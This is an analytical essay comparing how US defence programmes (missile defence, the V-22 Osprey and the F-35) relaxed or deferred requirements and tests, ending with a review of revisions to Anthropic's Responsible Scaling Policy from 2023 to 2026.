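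Other parts of the missile defence system have since proved effective in combat. Collins (2026), the agency's director, told Congress that Aegis, Patriot and THAAD had helped to save thousands of lives during Iranian and Houthi attacks, and that THAAD, which intercepts short- to intermediate-range missiles, had used hundreds of interceptors to defend Israel. Collins did not mention any use of the ground-based interceptors in combat. THAAD's history also shows the risk of rushing. According to GAO, pressure to field it early nearly led to its cancellation in 1998, after problems in eight of its first nine flight tests, and it began to succeed after its manager adopted a more careful approach.

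### What a block means without a minimum

In practice, Block 2004 consisted of whatever equipment was ready at the end of a two-year period. This resembled the "time-boxing" that software teams use, but the work left unfinished included testing whether the weapon worked. Because the interceptors had no minimum requirements to meet, the agency could deploy them without a waiver. GAO concluded that accountability had come to mean delivering some capability within the available funding. Almost any block would seem to meet that standard.

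This would have mattered less if Block 2004 had remained a test bed, since nobody relies on a test bed for protection. Once the block's purpose changed, the agency needed at least one firm condition, even a modest one, such as a successful intercept with production-standard hardware before it declared any interceptor operational. The number of interceptors and the design of later blocks could have stayed flexible. Aldridge was probably right that nobody could write a full specification for the system in 2001, but the agency could have set a minimum for the first block without one.

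In 2006, GAO also recommended that the Pentagon check whether two-year blocks left enough time to gain the necessary knowledge and, if they did not, define blocks by events such as a demonstrated increase in capability. The Pentagon partly agreed but said its two-year blocks were already compatible with this approach.

### Repairs and replacements

The agency kept adding interceptors while it was still repairing earlier ones. In 2013 the Secretary of Defense announced an increase from 30 to 44 by the end of 2017. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2015) found that the agency had put building new interceptors ahead of fixing those already in silos, which increased the risk to the forces relying on them. An intercept test in fiscal year 2014 was a milestone for the second version of the kill vehicle, but flight testing was several years behind schedule and the cost of demonstrating that version had reached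 $1.98 billion.

The agency next tried a redesigned kill vehicle, which it began developing in 2015. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), the Pentagon's cost assessment office advised it to develop alternative designs for some components until the main design had proved itself. The agency declined because this would take longer, and it selected components with known performance risks. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reported that the cost more than tripled before the Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019. The Pentagon did at least refuse to go ahead, and it did so before any of the new kill vehicles entered service.

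By then the agency had better evidence that the existing interceptors could work. In March 2019 it launched two of them at a target representing an intercontinental missile and intercepted it, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. But GAO noted in 2020 that the Pentagon's operational testers had been unable to measure the system's effectiveness for more than a decade because there had been too little flight and ground testing. The Pentagon had spent about $53 billion on the ground-based system over 25 years.

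The agency is now developing a replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor. The existing interceptors were nearing the end of their planned 20-year life when GAO reviewed the new program in June 2024. GAO's summary, *Missile Defense* (2024), warned that the agency was testing the new design with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it. The agency again planned to overlap design and production, this time to speed up flight testing. It wanted to field the interceptor by 2028, and Congress was pressing for an earlier date, according to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024).

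The date has since slipped to 2030, mainly because the rocket motors have been difficult to produce. Collins told Congress in April 2026 that early production would begin in 2028, but that the complete interceptor would not be flight-tested until 2029. The agency also plans to test at least once a quarter for Golden Dome, the wider missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. More frequent tests would help fill the long-standing gap in evidence, although Collins described the strategy as "schedule-based".

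## The V-22 Osprey: key minimums met while safety tests were cut

The V-22 Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps wanted it to replace ageing transport helicopters and carry 24 troops faster and farther. Unlike the interceptors of Block 2004, the V-22 had written minimums, and by 2000 the Marine version had met all 13 of its key performance parameters. That year, two crashes killed 23 Marines. None of the 13 parameters limited how often the aircraft could crash, and the Navy, which ran the programme, had cut tests of a known hazard to save time and money.

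The programme was already late. It began in 1981, and an early plan was to have a usable Marine version by 1992. The Defense Secretary tried to cancel it in 1989 because of its cost, but Congress kept paying for development. By 1999 the Navy was working towards a decision on full-rate production in December 2000, and the programme office hoped to bring that forward to October.

### Vortex ring state

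A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends quickly with little forward speed, air flows up around the rotor almost as fast as the rotor pushes it down, and the rotor loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state. Adding power, a natural response to sinking, makes it worse. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Defense Secretary appointed after the second crash, explained that the pilot must gain forward speed instead. An aircraft about to land does not have enough height to do this.

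Any helicopter can enter this state. Most vibrate noticeably first, and at low altitude the usual result is a hard landing. The V-22 has a rotor at each wingtip, so one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it. The aircraft then rolls sharply, drops its nose and dives, and a pilot who tries to level the wings can make the roll worse. The V-22 can also reach a dangerous rate of descent quickly. The flight manual warned pilots not to exceed 800 feet per minute below 40 knots, but in a simulator at just under that speed, pulling the control lever fully back produced a descent of more than 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds.

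The programme's safety engineers had recorded the hazard in 1995, but without mentioning a roll. They rated it potentially catastrophic but remote, and listed training as the only control.

### From 103 test conditions to 33

Flight testing of the production design began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. The original plan included 103 test conditions for the aircraft's flying qualities, which varied speed, weight and rate of descent and covered vortex ring state. According to GAO, the programme cut the number to 49 to get back on budget and schedule, and pilots flew only 33. The 16 they did not fly were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft, and included some of the conditions closest to a landing with a full load of troops.

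Managers proposed replacing some flying with simulator time, but the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. Developers also made only four formation flights, totaling 11.7 hours, although the Marines would normally fly the aircraft in groups. They postponed another set of tests, meant to identify unsafe combinations of height and speed, until after the operational evaluation, in which military crews fly realistic missions.

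GAO saw the same problem across the Pentagon. A failed test could make a programme look less attractive and expose it to funding cuts, so managers had an incentive to limit open communication about test results and to postpone difficult tests, which were the most likely to reveal a serious fault. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000) concluded that officials had accepted a higher risk rather than delay the programme and possibly lose its funding, which was a reasonable fear after the attempted cancellation of 1989.

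### Waivers and relaxed requirements

Before the V-22's operational evaluation began in November 1999, the senior official responsible for the programme certified that the aircraft was ready, but also requested waivers for requirements it could not meet. The director of air warfare on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations approved the waivers in September 1999. One reason was that the aircraft exceeded all 13 of its key performance parameters.

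The waivers temporarily deferred the requirements to later tests, which would run from October 2000 to July 2004. By then the Navy expected to have built about 66 aircraft at the full production rate. In the meantime the V-22 could not fly in icing conditions or perform air combat manoeuvres, and it lacked crashworthy auxiliary fuel tanks and a system to warn pilots of a collision with the ground.

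GAO also listed 40 serious deficiencies that were still open when the Navy's inspection board recommended going ahead. Three had the most serious grade: failing lightning straps on the rotors, excessive lightning currents on internal fuel lines, and instability during vertical landings on ships. The board made its recommendation conditional on approval of a plan to resolve a number of the deficiencies. A plan was also enough to pass the technology reviews that GAO criticised in 2006.

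Some written requirements also changed before the evaluation. The maximum distance for a short take-off on land rose from 500 feet to 3,000, and the required number of oxygen stations on board fell from seven to four. There may have been good reasons to allow a longer take-off, since the V-22 can also rise vertically and a separate limit of 300 feet applied on ships. But the panel's table of requirements, published in 2001, shows only the 3,000-foot limit, marked green as met, so a reader could not tell that it had been relaxed.

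The V-22 had to go at least 1.4 hours between failures, but it managed 0.7 flight hours in the later and better part of the evaluation. The programme manager complained that evaluators had made the requirement harder by switching from operating hours to flight hours without lowering the minimum. The complaint was fair, but the switch does not explain the whole shortfall. About 30% of operating time was on the ground, so 0.7 flight hours would be about 1.0 operating hours, still well below 1.4. None of the three helicopters the panel used for comparison reached 1.4 flight hours either.

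### What the 13 parameters measured

The 13 key performance parameters included range, speed, payload and the ability to operate from ships. The requirements set no overall limit on the accident rate, which was normal for a new aircraft, but they did include narrower safety ones. For example, the flight control system could have no more than one catastrophic failure in 10 million flight hours. Engineers used analysis to show that it complied, because no test programme could fly that long.

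The designers had similar priorities. When they compared designs, they gave the most weight to range, speed, payload and fitting on ships, about half as much to reliability, and still less to crashworthiness and handling. The panel concluded that "the aircraft performed as it was designed". Its finding that the V-22 met every key parameter is therefore compatible with GAO's criticism of the tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later required sponsors to address occupant protection at the top level. That requirement would have been useful here, but only if the programme had also kept the tests needed to check it.

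### How many requirements did it miss?

The official counts of waivers and missed requirements differ. After a draft of the Inspector General's report leaked, the Marine Corps defended the aircraft with its own figures, which Flight International reported.

| Counted by | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 21 | Waivers requested before the evaluation |
| Inspector General | 22 | Waived deficiencies that the Navy's test team called major |
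| Inspector General | 24 | Other waived deficiencies, classed as non-major |
| Marine Corps | 17 of 243 | Minimums not met at the start of the evaluation |

GAO counted one waiver for both the failure rate and the false alarm rate, while the Inspector General listed them as two deficiencies. Counting them separately would raise GAO's total from 21 to 22, the same as the Inspector General's. But the items on the two lists do not match exactly, so this may explain only part of the difference. The Inspector General's draft gave 23, which the final version corrected to 22.

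The Marine Corps' 17 is a count of minimums, and not every deficiency is a missed minimum. The 22 major deficiencies include faults in particular parts, such as cracking rubber clamps and an unreliable cockpit display. Some missed requirements, such as a rescue hoist cable of 205 feet instead of 235, are among the 24 non-major items. The 17 therefore probably come from both of the Inspector General's lists.

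The larger disagreement was about how serious the waived deficiencies were. The Navy denied that any were major, and the Marine Corps said that the 22 waivers were unrelated to safety. The Marine Corps' claim is hard to accept because the list includes crashworthy fuel tanks, a ground-collision warning system and unqualified parts in the pilots' shoulder harnesses. Despite its denial, the Navy agreed to produce a plan for correcting, testing and funding the waived items.

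The 46 items on the Inspector General's two lists did not include vortex ring state. The Navy had removed the tests for it by revising the test programme, so the count of waivers left out the most dangerous gap in the evidence.

### The Arizona crash

On the night of 8 April 2000, two V-22s approached an airport at Marana, Arizona, to practise evacuating civilians as part of the evaluation. The lead pilot began the descent late, with a tailwind, and came down faster than normal. The second pilot had trouble staying in position, climbed briefly and then descended steeply. At about 300 feet, flying at 40 knots and sinking at more than 2,000 feet per minute, the second aircraft rolled out of control. It hit the ground upside down, killing all 19 Marines on board. Investigators concluded that it had most likely entered vortex ring state, stalled its rotor blades, or both.

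The pilots had exceeded the manual's descent limit of 800 feet per minute, so missing tests were not the direct cause. But the pilots may not have understood the risk. The manual put the warning about vortex ring state in the wrong section, under "settling with power". The Navy uses that term for a different, milder problem and calls vortex ring state "power settling". The Army and Air Force use the two terms the other way around, and the engineer who wrote the warning had trained as an Army pilot.

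Later tests indicate what the Navy could have learned before the crash. Until then, test pilots checking the 800-foot-per-minute descent limit had flown only ten test points below 40 knots and had never descended faster than 1,700 feet per minute. The Navy stopped there because the evaluation team said it could work within the limit. In the thorough investigation that began after the crash, pilots flew 57 test events and fully entered vortex ring state seven times, at descent rates of 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute, with less warning than most helicopters give.

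If the cut tests had included such steep descents, they would probably have revealed the weak warning and the violent roll, which the Pentagon's testing office said it had not expected. The Navy could then have improved the manual, the training and perhaps the cockpit warnings. Tests that stayed near the 800-foot limit would only have confirmed that the limit was safe. More tests of a single aircraft also might not have been enough, because investigators could not rule out that the lead aircraft's wake had contributed. Crews had reported two other unexplained rolls while flying in formation during the evaluation.

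As the U.S. Marine Corps (2000) stressed after the crash, this was a production aircraft, not an experimental one. But it had carried troops into flight conditions that its developers had not fully explored. The panel later said engineers should find such hazards before an operational evaluation, and asked whether these evaluations needed real troops on board.

### The North Carolina crash

The cut tests would not have prevented the second crash. On 11 December 2000, a V-22 from the Marines' first operational squadron was making a routine night approach in North Carolina when a hydraulic line failed because an electrical wire had rubbed through it inside one of the cramped engine housings. The aircraft should have remained flyable, although one rotor responded more slowly than the other. Following the emergency procedure, the pilots reset the flight control system, but each reset triggered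 a software fault. After several attempts, the aircraft went out of control and crashed, killing all four Marines on board. Route Fifty's *Software was secondary cause of Osprey crash, JAG finds* (2001) reports that the official investigation named software as a secondary cause.

Other tests might have found the fault. Before the crash, Boeing had not tested the software with this particular hydraulic failure, and in 1996 it had checked a set of abnormal conditions only by analysis. There had also been a warning in February 2000, when another V-22 suffered a similar failure just after take-off. The pilot landed before having time to press reset, so the software fault did not appear. The Marines replaced the hydraulic line and returned the aircraft to service.

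### The phased return to flight

The Marine Corps had already tried a phased return after the Arizona crash. In May 2000, a month after the crash, it announced that flights would resume with essential crew and that passengers would follow (American Forces Press Service, 2000). Investigators were then still studying vortex ring state. Restricting passengers put fewer people at risk, but it did not reveal the software fault that killed four Marines in December.

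After the second crash, the Marine Corps stopped flying the V-22 and asked for a delay to the production decision. The panel then recommended that the Pentagon cut production to the lowest rate that would keep the factories going and spend the savings on redesign and testing. A lower rate would also leave fewer aircraft to modify later. The panel's estimates suggest that slowing production for several years would raise the cost of each Marine aircraft moderately, from $47.6 million under the existing plan to as much as $51.4 million, an 8% increase.

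Flying would resume in four stages: developmental tests, operational tests, training, and forming and deploying the first combat squadron. Before each stage, senior government and company leaders would hold a flight-readiness review. Passengers and night flights would remain restricted until the programme had dealt with the known risks. The panel also wanted the software and emergency procedures evaluated at Boeing's test facilities before any flights, and it wanted the Navy to extend its tests of steep descents and formation flying.

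The Marine version entered service in 2007, six years later than the Navy had planned before the crashes. The fix for vortex ring state seems to have worked. U.S. Air Force investigators ruled out vortex ring state as a cause of a 2010 Osprey crash in Afghanistan, and reviews of more recent fatal crashes point to mechanical failures and human error.

The other hazard from Arizona, the effect of one Osprey's wake on another, lasted longer. In 2012 an Osprey rolled out of control and crashed, injuring all five crew members, and the investigation faulted the understanding of these wake effects, according to Breaking Defense's *AFSOC Crash Report Faults Understanding of Osprey Wake Effects* (2012). The panel had asked for more formation tests eleven years earlier. The programme appears to have dealt better with the hazard that investigators had blamed for 19 deaths than with the one they had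 only been unable to rule out as a cause.

### The reviews of December 2025

Two reviews published in December 2025 found that the programme still had trouble resolving known risks. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 28 unresolved risks, rated serious or medium, with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen had been open for six to 14 years. Four accidents since 2022 had killed 20 service members.

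The rate of serious accidents had also risen. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, compared 2023 and 2024 with the previous eight years. The Marine Corps' rate rose from 8.6 to 13.9 per 100,000 flight hours, and the Air Force's from 50.6 to 88.7. The rates for 2023 and 2024 are based on only 18 accidents, so part of the increase may be chance. But the Air Force's Osprey also had a higher rate than the service's other aircraft in each of the previous ten years.

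The Navy's own review found that seven of the 12 most severe V-22 accidents in four years involved failures of parts that the programme office had already identified as a danger, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). One was a gearbox failure that killed eight people off Japan in November 2023. ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear* reported that programme leaders had known such a failure could destroy an aircraft and kill its crew. The full repair will take until 2034.

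Most of these deficiencies are different from those the Navy waived in 1999. Their median age is nine years, so the programme identified about half of them in 2016 or later, long after the V-22 had entered service. A stricter gate in 2000 might have missed many of them. The panel's last readiness review came with the first combat squadron, and after that the programme had no comparable point at which it had to resolve a risk before flying could continue. Officials told GAO that shifting funding priorities, difficult engineering and the need to take aircraft out of use across three services had hampered repairs. The Navy also found that earlier reviews, including one in 2001, had no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

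A risk rated "medium" can still be catastrophic, because the ratings combine how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. In 1995 the engineers had rated vortex ring state as catastrophic but remote, which the programme treated as medium.

GAO recommended a clear structure for resolving known risks on time, with periodic reviews and defined responsibilities. The Pentagon agreed to this and to GAO's four other recommendations, but all five were still open in July 2026.

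## The F-35: changed test conditions and work deferred between versions

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions. The Air Force's F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' F-35B takes off from short decks and lands vertically, and the Navy's F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. In 2010 the F-35A's estimated range fell just below the required minimum. The Pentagon changed the hypothetical flight that engineers used to calculate range, and the same aircraft then passed without a waiver or a lower minimum. Separately, the programme deferred unfinished work from each software version to the next.

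### Six nautical miles short

Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly to a target with its weapons and still return. For the F-35A, the required minimum was 590 nautical miles and the target was 690. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for December 2010, a regular report to Congress, estimated the radius at 584.

FlightGlobal obtained a leaked copy in 2011 and learned from people familiar with the design why the figure had dropped. The engine and electronics ran hotter than expected, so the aircraft had to divert more air from the engine for cooling, which reduced its radius by about 10 miles. A new estimate of fuel capacity reduced it by almost 9 more, and the weight and drag of a targeting sensor by another 3 or 4.

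The shortfall was only 1% of the minimum, or less than a minute's flying at cruising speed, but combat radius was a key performance parameter. Engineers considered raising the shut-off valves in the fuel tanks so the tanks would hold slightly more, or fitting new tanks into hollow spaces in the airframe. Officials also discussed changing the calculation, which set aside 5% of the fuel as a safety margin. The programme had intended to keep this margin until flight testing ended in 2016. Dropping it early would have added about 39 miles to the calculated radius.

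### A more favourable flight profile

According to InsideDefense's *Pentagon Slackens Difficult-To-Achieve JSF Performance Requirements* (2012), the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which then approved such minimums, changed another part of the calculation on 14 February 2012. It accepted a less demanding flight profile with a near-ideal cruising altitude and speed, which raised the estimate to 613 miles.

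The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for December 2011 gives the official explanation. The council had updated the ground rules to use the aircraft's best speed and altitude, which the programme now knew from testing, and with those values the F-35A exceeded its "original, unchanged" minimum. The report also stated that estimates for all key performance parameters were now acceptable, although its table still listed 584. The figure of 613 comes only from InsideDefense's unnamed sources. The December 2012 *SAR* put the estimate at 603 and attributed the latest increase to test results.

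| Date | F-35A combat radius (nautical miles) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 584 | Official estimate, old profile |
| February 2012 | 613 | Estimate reported by InsideDefense, new profile |
| December 2012 | 603 | Official estimate after further tests |
| December 2019 | 669 | Demonstrated performance |

There was a good case for the new profile. The Pentagon had set the minimum in 2002, four years before the first F-35A flew, when nobody knew which altitude and speed would suit the aircraft best. The old rules made the F-35A, but not the other two versions, fly much of its mission at an inefficient altitude. A pilot who needed to reach a distant target would normally choose the efficient altitude, so a minimum based on the old profile was not very informative.

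But the council changed the profile only after the aircraft had missed the minimum, and it left the minimum at 590 miles. If the Air Force needed 590 miles on the old profile, an equally demanding minimum on the new one would have been about 619, and the aircraft would still have been six miles short. If the Air Force needed 590 miles only under the best conditions, the old requirement had been too strict. The official explanation does not show which is true. Commanders also need to know the range in less favourable conditions, because enemy defences or bad weather can force a pilot away from the ideal altitude.

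The aircraft later did much better, with a demonstrated radius of 669 miles listed in the Department of Defense's *F-35 December 2019 SAR*. If the new profile still added about 29 miles, the F-35A would have reached roughly 640 on the old one, well above the minimum. According to the 2010 report, the estimate was preliminary and included margins. The council could probably have waited for more flight tests, at the risk of having to add fuel capacity later to aircraft already built.

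An AI developer could change its test conditions even more easily. Suppose its safeguards must block 95% of attempts to obtain weapons advice. The developer could keep the published 95% minimum but replace the most difficult attacks in the test with easier ones, and might reasonably argue that real users rarely try the difficult ones.

### A longer take-off for the F-35B

At the same meeting, the council extended the F-35B's maximum takeoff distance on a ship from 550 feet to 600. As the design matured, the estimated distance had risen from 524 feet to 544 in the official report for 2010, and by February 2012 it had reached 568, according to InsideDefense.

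The Department of Defense explained that the 550-foot limit assumed four aircraft launching together, a plan made for the older AV-8B Harrier. The Marine Corps no longer launched more than two aircraft together, so each had more deck available. Meeting the old limit would have required a more powerful engine or a much lighter aircraft, at excessive cost.

This is a better argument than the one for the F-35A, because it explains why the user needed less. The change was also visible in the requirement itself at first. The report for December 2011 lists the old baseline of 550 feet beside the new limit of 600. In the report for December 2012, after the Pentagon had approved a new baseline, both columns show 600, so someone who read only that report would not know that the limit had been shorter.

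The council was following a general policy in both cases. Since June 2010 it had reviewed the requirements of any programme whose costs had grown by more than 25%, and the average cost of an F-35, including development, had risen by 78% since 2001. Its chairman had also asked programmes to suggest key requirements they could relax to save money, an early form of the "relief" in the 2018 rules. The first requirements a programme suggests are likely to include those its system is about to miss.

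By December 2019 the F-35B had demonstrated a take-off in 471 feet with the same load as in the 2010 estimate. That was 79 feet shorter than the old limit, so the extra 50 feet turned out to be unnecessary.

### Turning, acceleration and protection from fire

The programme also relaxed some less important specifications. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reported in *F-35 JSF*, for fiscal year 2012, that the programme intended to accept wider turns and slower acceleration. FlightGlobal summarised the figures for all three versions. A sustained turn is one the aircraft can hold without losing speed or height. A higher figure in g (multiples of the force of gravity) means a tighter turn at a given speed.

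| Version | Sustained turn, old specification | Sustained turn, new specification | Extra time allowed from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A | 5.3 g | 4.6 g | 8 seconds |
| F-35B | 5.0 g | 4.5 g | 16 seconds |
| F-35C | 5.1 g | 5.0 g | At least 43 seconds |

The only reason DOT&E gave was the results of performance and handling evaluations. In other words, the programme had measured what the aircraft could do and moved the specification towards it. There may have been a military argument that pilots could manage with less performance, as there was for the F-35B's take-off, but DOT&E did not report one.

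In 2008 the programme saved weight by removing a fire suppression system, a shut-off valve for flammable coolant, and fuses that protected fuel-filled hydraulic lines. Tests with live ammunition later confirmed the danger, and DOT&E reported that removing the valve and fuses had made the aircraft 25% more vulnerable. Without all three protections, the F-35 no longer met its requirement to be less vulnerable than comparable older aircraft. The programme was considering whether to restore the valve, but not the fuses. By late 2012 the F-35A was within 273 pounds of the maximum weight at which it could meet its contract specifications, so there was little room to put equipment back.

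The ejection seat raised a similar question about acceptable risk. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal year 2015 describes two sled tests, one with a 103-pound dummy and one with a 136-pound dummy, in which the seat failed the criteria for neck injury. The programme and the services then barred pilots under 136 pounds, but a pilot of exactly 136 pounds could still fly, even though the seat had failed at that weight. For pilots between 136 and 165 pounds, they accepted a "serious" risk, based on a 23% probability of death. DOT&E did not know why they considered this acceptable.

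### How faults passed from Block 2B to Block 3i

The F-35 depends on software to combine information from its sensors, warn the pilot of threats and aim its weapons. The programme planned to deliver this software in blocks of increasing capability.

| Block | Intended use |
|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Initial training |
| 2A | Advanced training |
| 2B | Limited combat |
| 3i | Limited combat, using new processors |
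| 3F | Full combat |

The programme ended flight testing of Block 2B in May 2015 with known faults, and at the end of July the Marine Corps declared its first F-35Bs ready for combat. Each could carry two bombs and two air-to-air missiles. According to DOT&E, the pilot's threat displays were ambiguous, and the aircraft would need outside help in combat to avoid threats and find targets.

The programme carried out 12 of 15 planned weapons tests, which checked whether the aircraft could find a target and hit it. None of the 12 showed that a pilot could complete the attack unaided under the planned conditions. In 11 of them, the controllers running the test had to intervene to get around faults in the aircraft. The programme also changed the scenario in three of those 11 and in the twelfth, for instance by limiting how the target could manoeuvre. It moved one of the three remaining tests to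 Block 3i and the other two to Block 3F.

DOT&E considered the deferral necessary because the later blocks were already behind schedule and needed the test teams. Staying on Block 2B would have delayed those blocks further. Dillard and Ford had identified this problem with overlapping blocks in their simulation.

The later blocks still fell behind schedule despite the deferrals. The programme had intended Block 3i to run existing functions on new processors, with no added capabilities and none of the earlier faults. But engineers transferred the Block 2B software before it was mature, so its faults carried over, and the new electronics caused further stability problems. Flight testing began in May 2014, restarted that September and again in March 2015, and finished in October 2015, eight months late.

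Block 3F then had 50 weapons tests to complete, including the two from Block 2B. At the previous rate of about one a month, they would have taken more than four years, but the programme had about a year and a half. It selected 15 tests as essential and planned to do another 33 only if time allowed, so some might never be done. DOT&E warned that deleting many of the tests would put the aircraft's readiness for combat at significant risk.

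Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft in the meantime. DOT&E expected about 340 to be built by 2017, when the programme hoped to finish development testing, and all of them would need modifications for full combat capability. The Pentagon was also considering committing, before operational testing ended, to buy as many as 270 more for the US services. DOT&E asked whether this would leave the contractor enough incentive to fix known problems, and suggested making the purchase depend on successful tests.

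A former official told Host, in *Lockheed Martin could be financially liable to DoD for unmet F-35 SDD*, that the company might have to compensate the Pentagon for any development requirements it never met, subject to negotiation. By September 2019, more than a year after the last development flight, the programme had closed 493 of its 536 requirements, leaving 8% open.

### The Air Force's five fixes

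The Air Force was less willing than the Marine Corps to accept inherited faults. It insisted that the programme fix five of the most severe Block 2B deficiencies before the final Block 3i software went into its first combat-ready aircraft. It hoped to declare those aircraft ready in August 2016, with December as the latest acceptable date.

In December 2015 the Air Force told the requirements council that Block 3i might not meet its conditions, and rated its own plan "red". The Air Force still met its target date, as the official report for December 2019 dates the F-35A's readiness to August 2016. The date alone does not prove that all five fixes fully worked, and Block 3i was still a version for limited combat. But the programme had to deal with those faults in Block 3i rather than defer them to Block 3F.

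Several things probably helped. The Air Force named particular faults, which made it harder for the programme to satisfy the Air Force with a general plan for improvement. It also reported the problem with four months to spare before the deadline. It had a strong reason to be strict because its own pilots would have to fly the aircraft in combat.

The Marine Corps chose differently despite having the same reason. Each service set its own definition of "ready", so how strict this gate was depended on who controlled it and how urgently they wanted the aircraft.

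### Block 4 and the six-month releases

Development flights ended in April 2018, and the programme moved on to Block 4, a long series of upgrades. The programme planned to release software every six months, with each release adding capabilities and correcting old faults. DOT&E (2024) concluded that this pace was neither achievable nor sustainable, and that trying to keep to it had put new capabilities behind the original schedule.

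The programme had too few laboratories and test aircraft for such frequent releases. It had expected to replace some test flights with simulation, but made no significant additions to its simulators. Teams therefore tested software in the air, fixed what went wrong and flew again. They also used aircraft belonging to the operational testers, whose main job was to judge the finished product.

The individual releases had varied problems:

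- **30R03** added a system that automatically prevents the aircraft from flying into the ground. The programme moved on to the next release before it had finished testing the system on the F-35C, so that version did not receive it at the time.
- **30R05** had significant unresolved faults, and the programme and the services decided not to field it.
- **30R07** went to the Marine Corps' F-35Bs after testers had completed only one of 14 planned live tests with a new guided bomb. The programme deferred the rest to later releases.
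- **30R08** began flight testing in December 2021, when the programme extended the interval between releases to 12 months. More than two years later, it was still not ready and had introduced new faults into functions that had worked before.

The decision on 30R05 shows that the programme could refuse a release, although it did so partly to get on with the next one. The trouble with 30R08 is more relevant to AI because it shows that an update can break something that passed its tests in an earlier version. A developer that adds abilities to a model therefore cannot assume that the old safeguards still work. It has to check the safety minimum again at every increment and schedule time for this.

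New hardware caused further delays. Block 4 depends on upgraded processors, and in 2019 the Pentagon expected the first aircraft with them in January 2023. It stopped accepting these aircraft in July 2023 because their software was not ready. A year later it began accepting them with an interim version of the software, which fell short of the original requirement and was suitable for training but not for combat.

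The Pentagon has since reduced the scope of Block 4. In 2025, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reported that limited progress had added years to the upgrade's schedule. It put the acquisition cost of the whole F-35 programme at $89.5 billion, or about 23%, above the 2012 baseline. Production problems were still delaying aircraft, and the late aircraft did not fully meet their specifications.

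## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed the safeguards that increasingly capable models would need, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause but kept the safeguards it had already built.

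### The original design

Anthropic built the policy from "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter AI Safety Level, its term for a set of safeguards. Level 2 covered its existing models. Level 3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

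According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Each level was therefore close to a safety minimum. As written, the rule was stricter than the US weapons rule, under which missing a minimum only triggers a review.

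A footnote in the policy allowed an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's own thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

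After this change, one careless competitor could be enough to release Anthropic from its minimum. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not include the broader exception among the eleven notable changes from October 2024 in its changelog. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the opening would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

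### A test three days late

When Anthropic published the second version, it reviewed how well it had followed the first. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls on its page of policy updates.

| Subject | Shortfall | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every three months | The latest tests finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Tests of autonomy | The company replaced the tests named in the policy with others it considered better | Clarified the rule on replacing tests |
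| Drawing out a model's full abilities | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| A sixfold safety margin below each threshold, measured by the scale of training | Tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin | Replaced the figure with a more general requirement |

Anthropic explained that a three-month cycle had forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. This is reasonable, and a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would still trigger new tests. But Anthropic doubled the interval to six months, when 100 days would have covered the late test. Similarly, when the F-35's combat radius fell slightly short, a rule was relaxed, and the explanation was defensible. To Anthropic's credit, it reported its shortfalls itself, whereas outside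 auditors uncovered many of those in the defence programmes.

The second version also loosened some requirements and tightened others. The first version automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the second, this ability only prompted more tests, because Anthropic no longer thought it called for level 3. The company also stopped promising that level-2 security would prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. But Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and could no longer rely on a fixed list of tests. This put the burden of proof on the developer, although an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

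### Insiders and the first use of level 3

In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below it. It said that dangerous abilities did not fall neatly into levels. Without this change, Anthropic would probably have had to define its level-4 tests by about May, when it first applied the level-3 safeguards.

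Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about which attackers the level-3 security measures had to stop from stealing a model's weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

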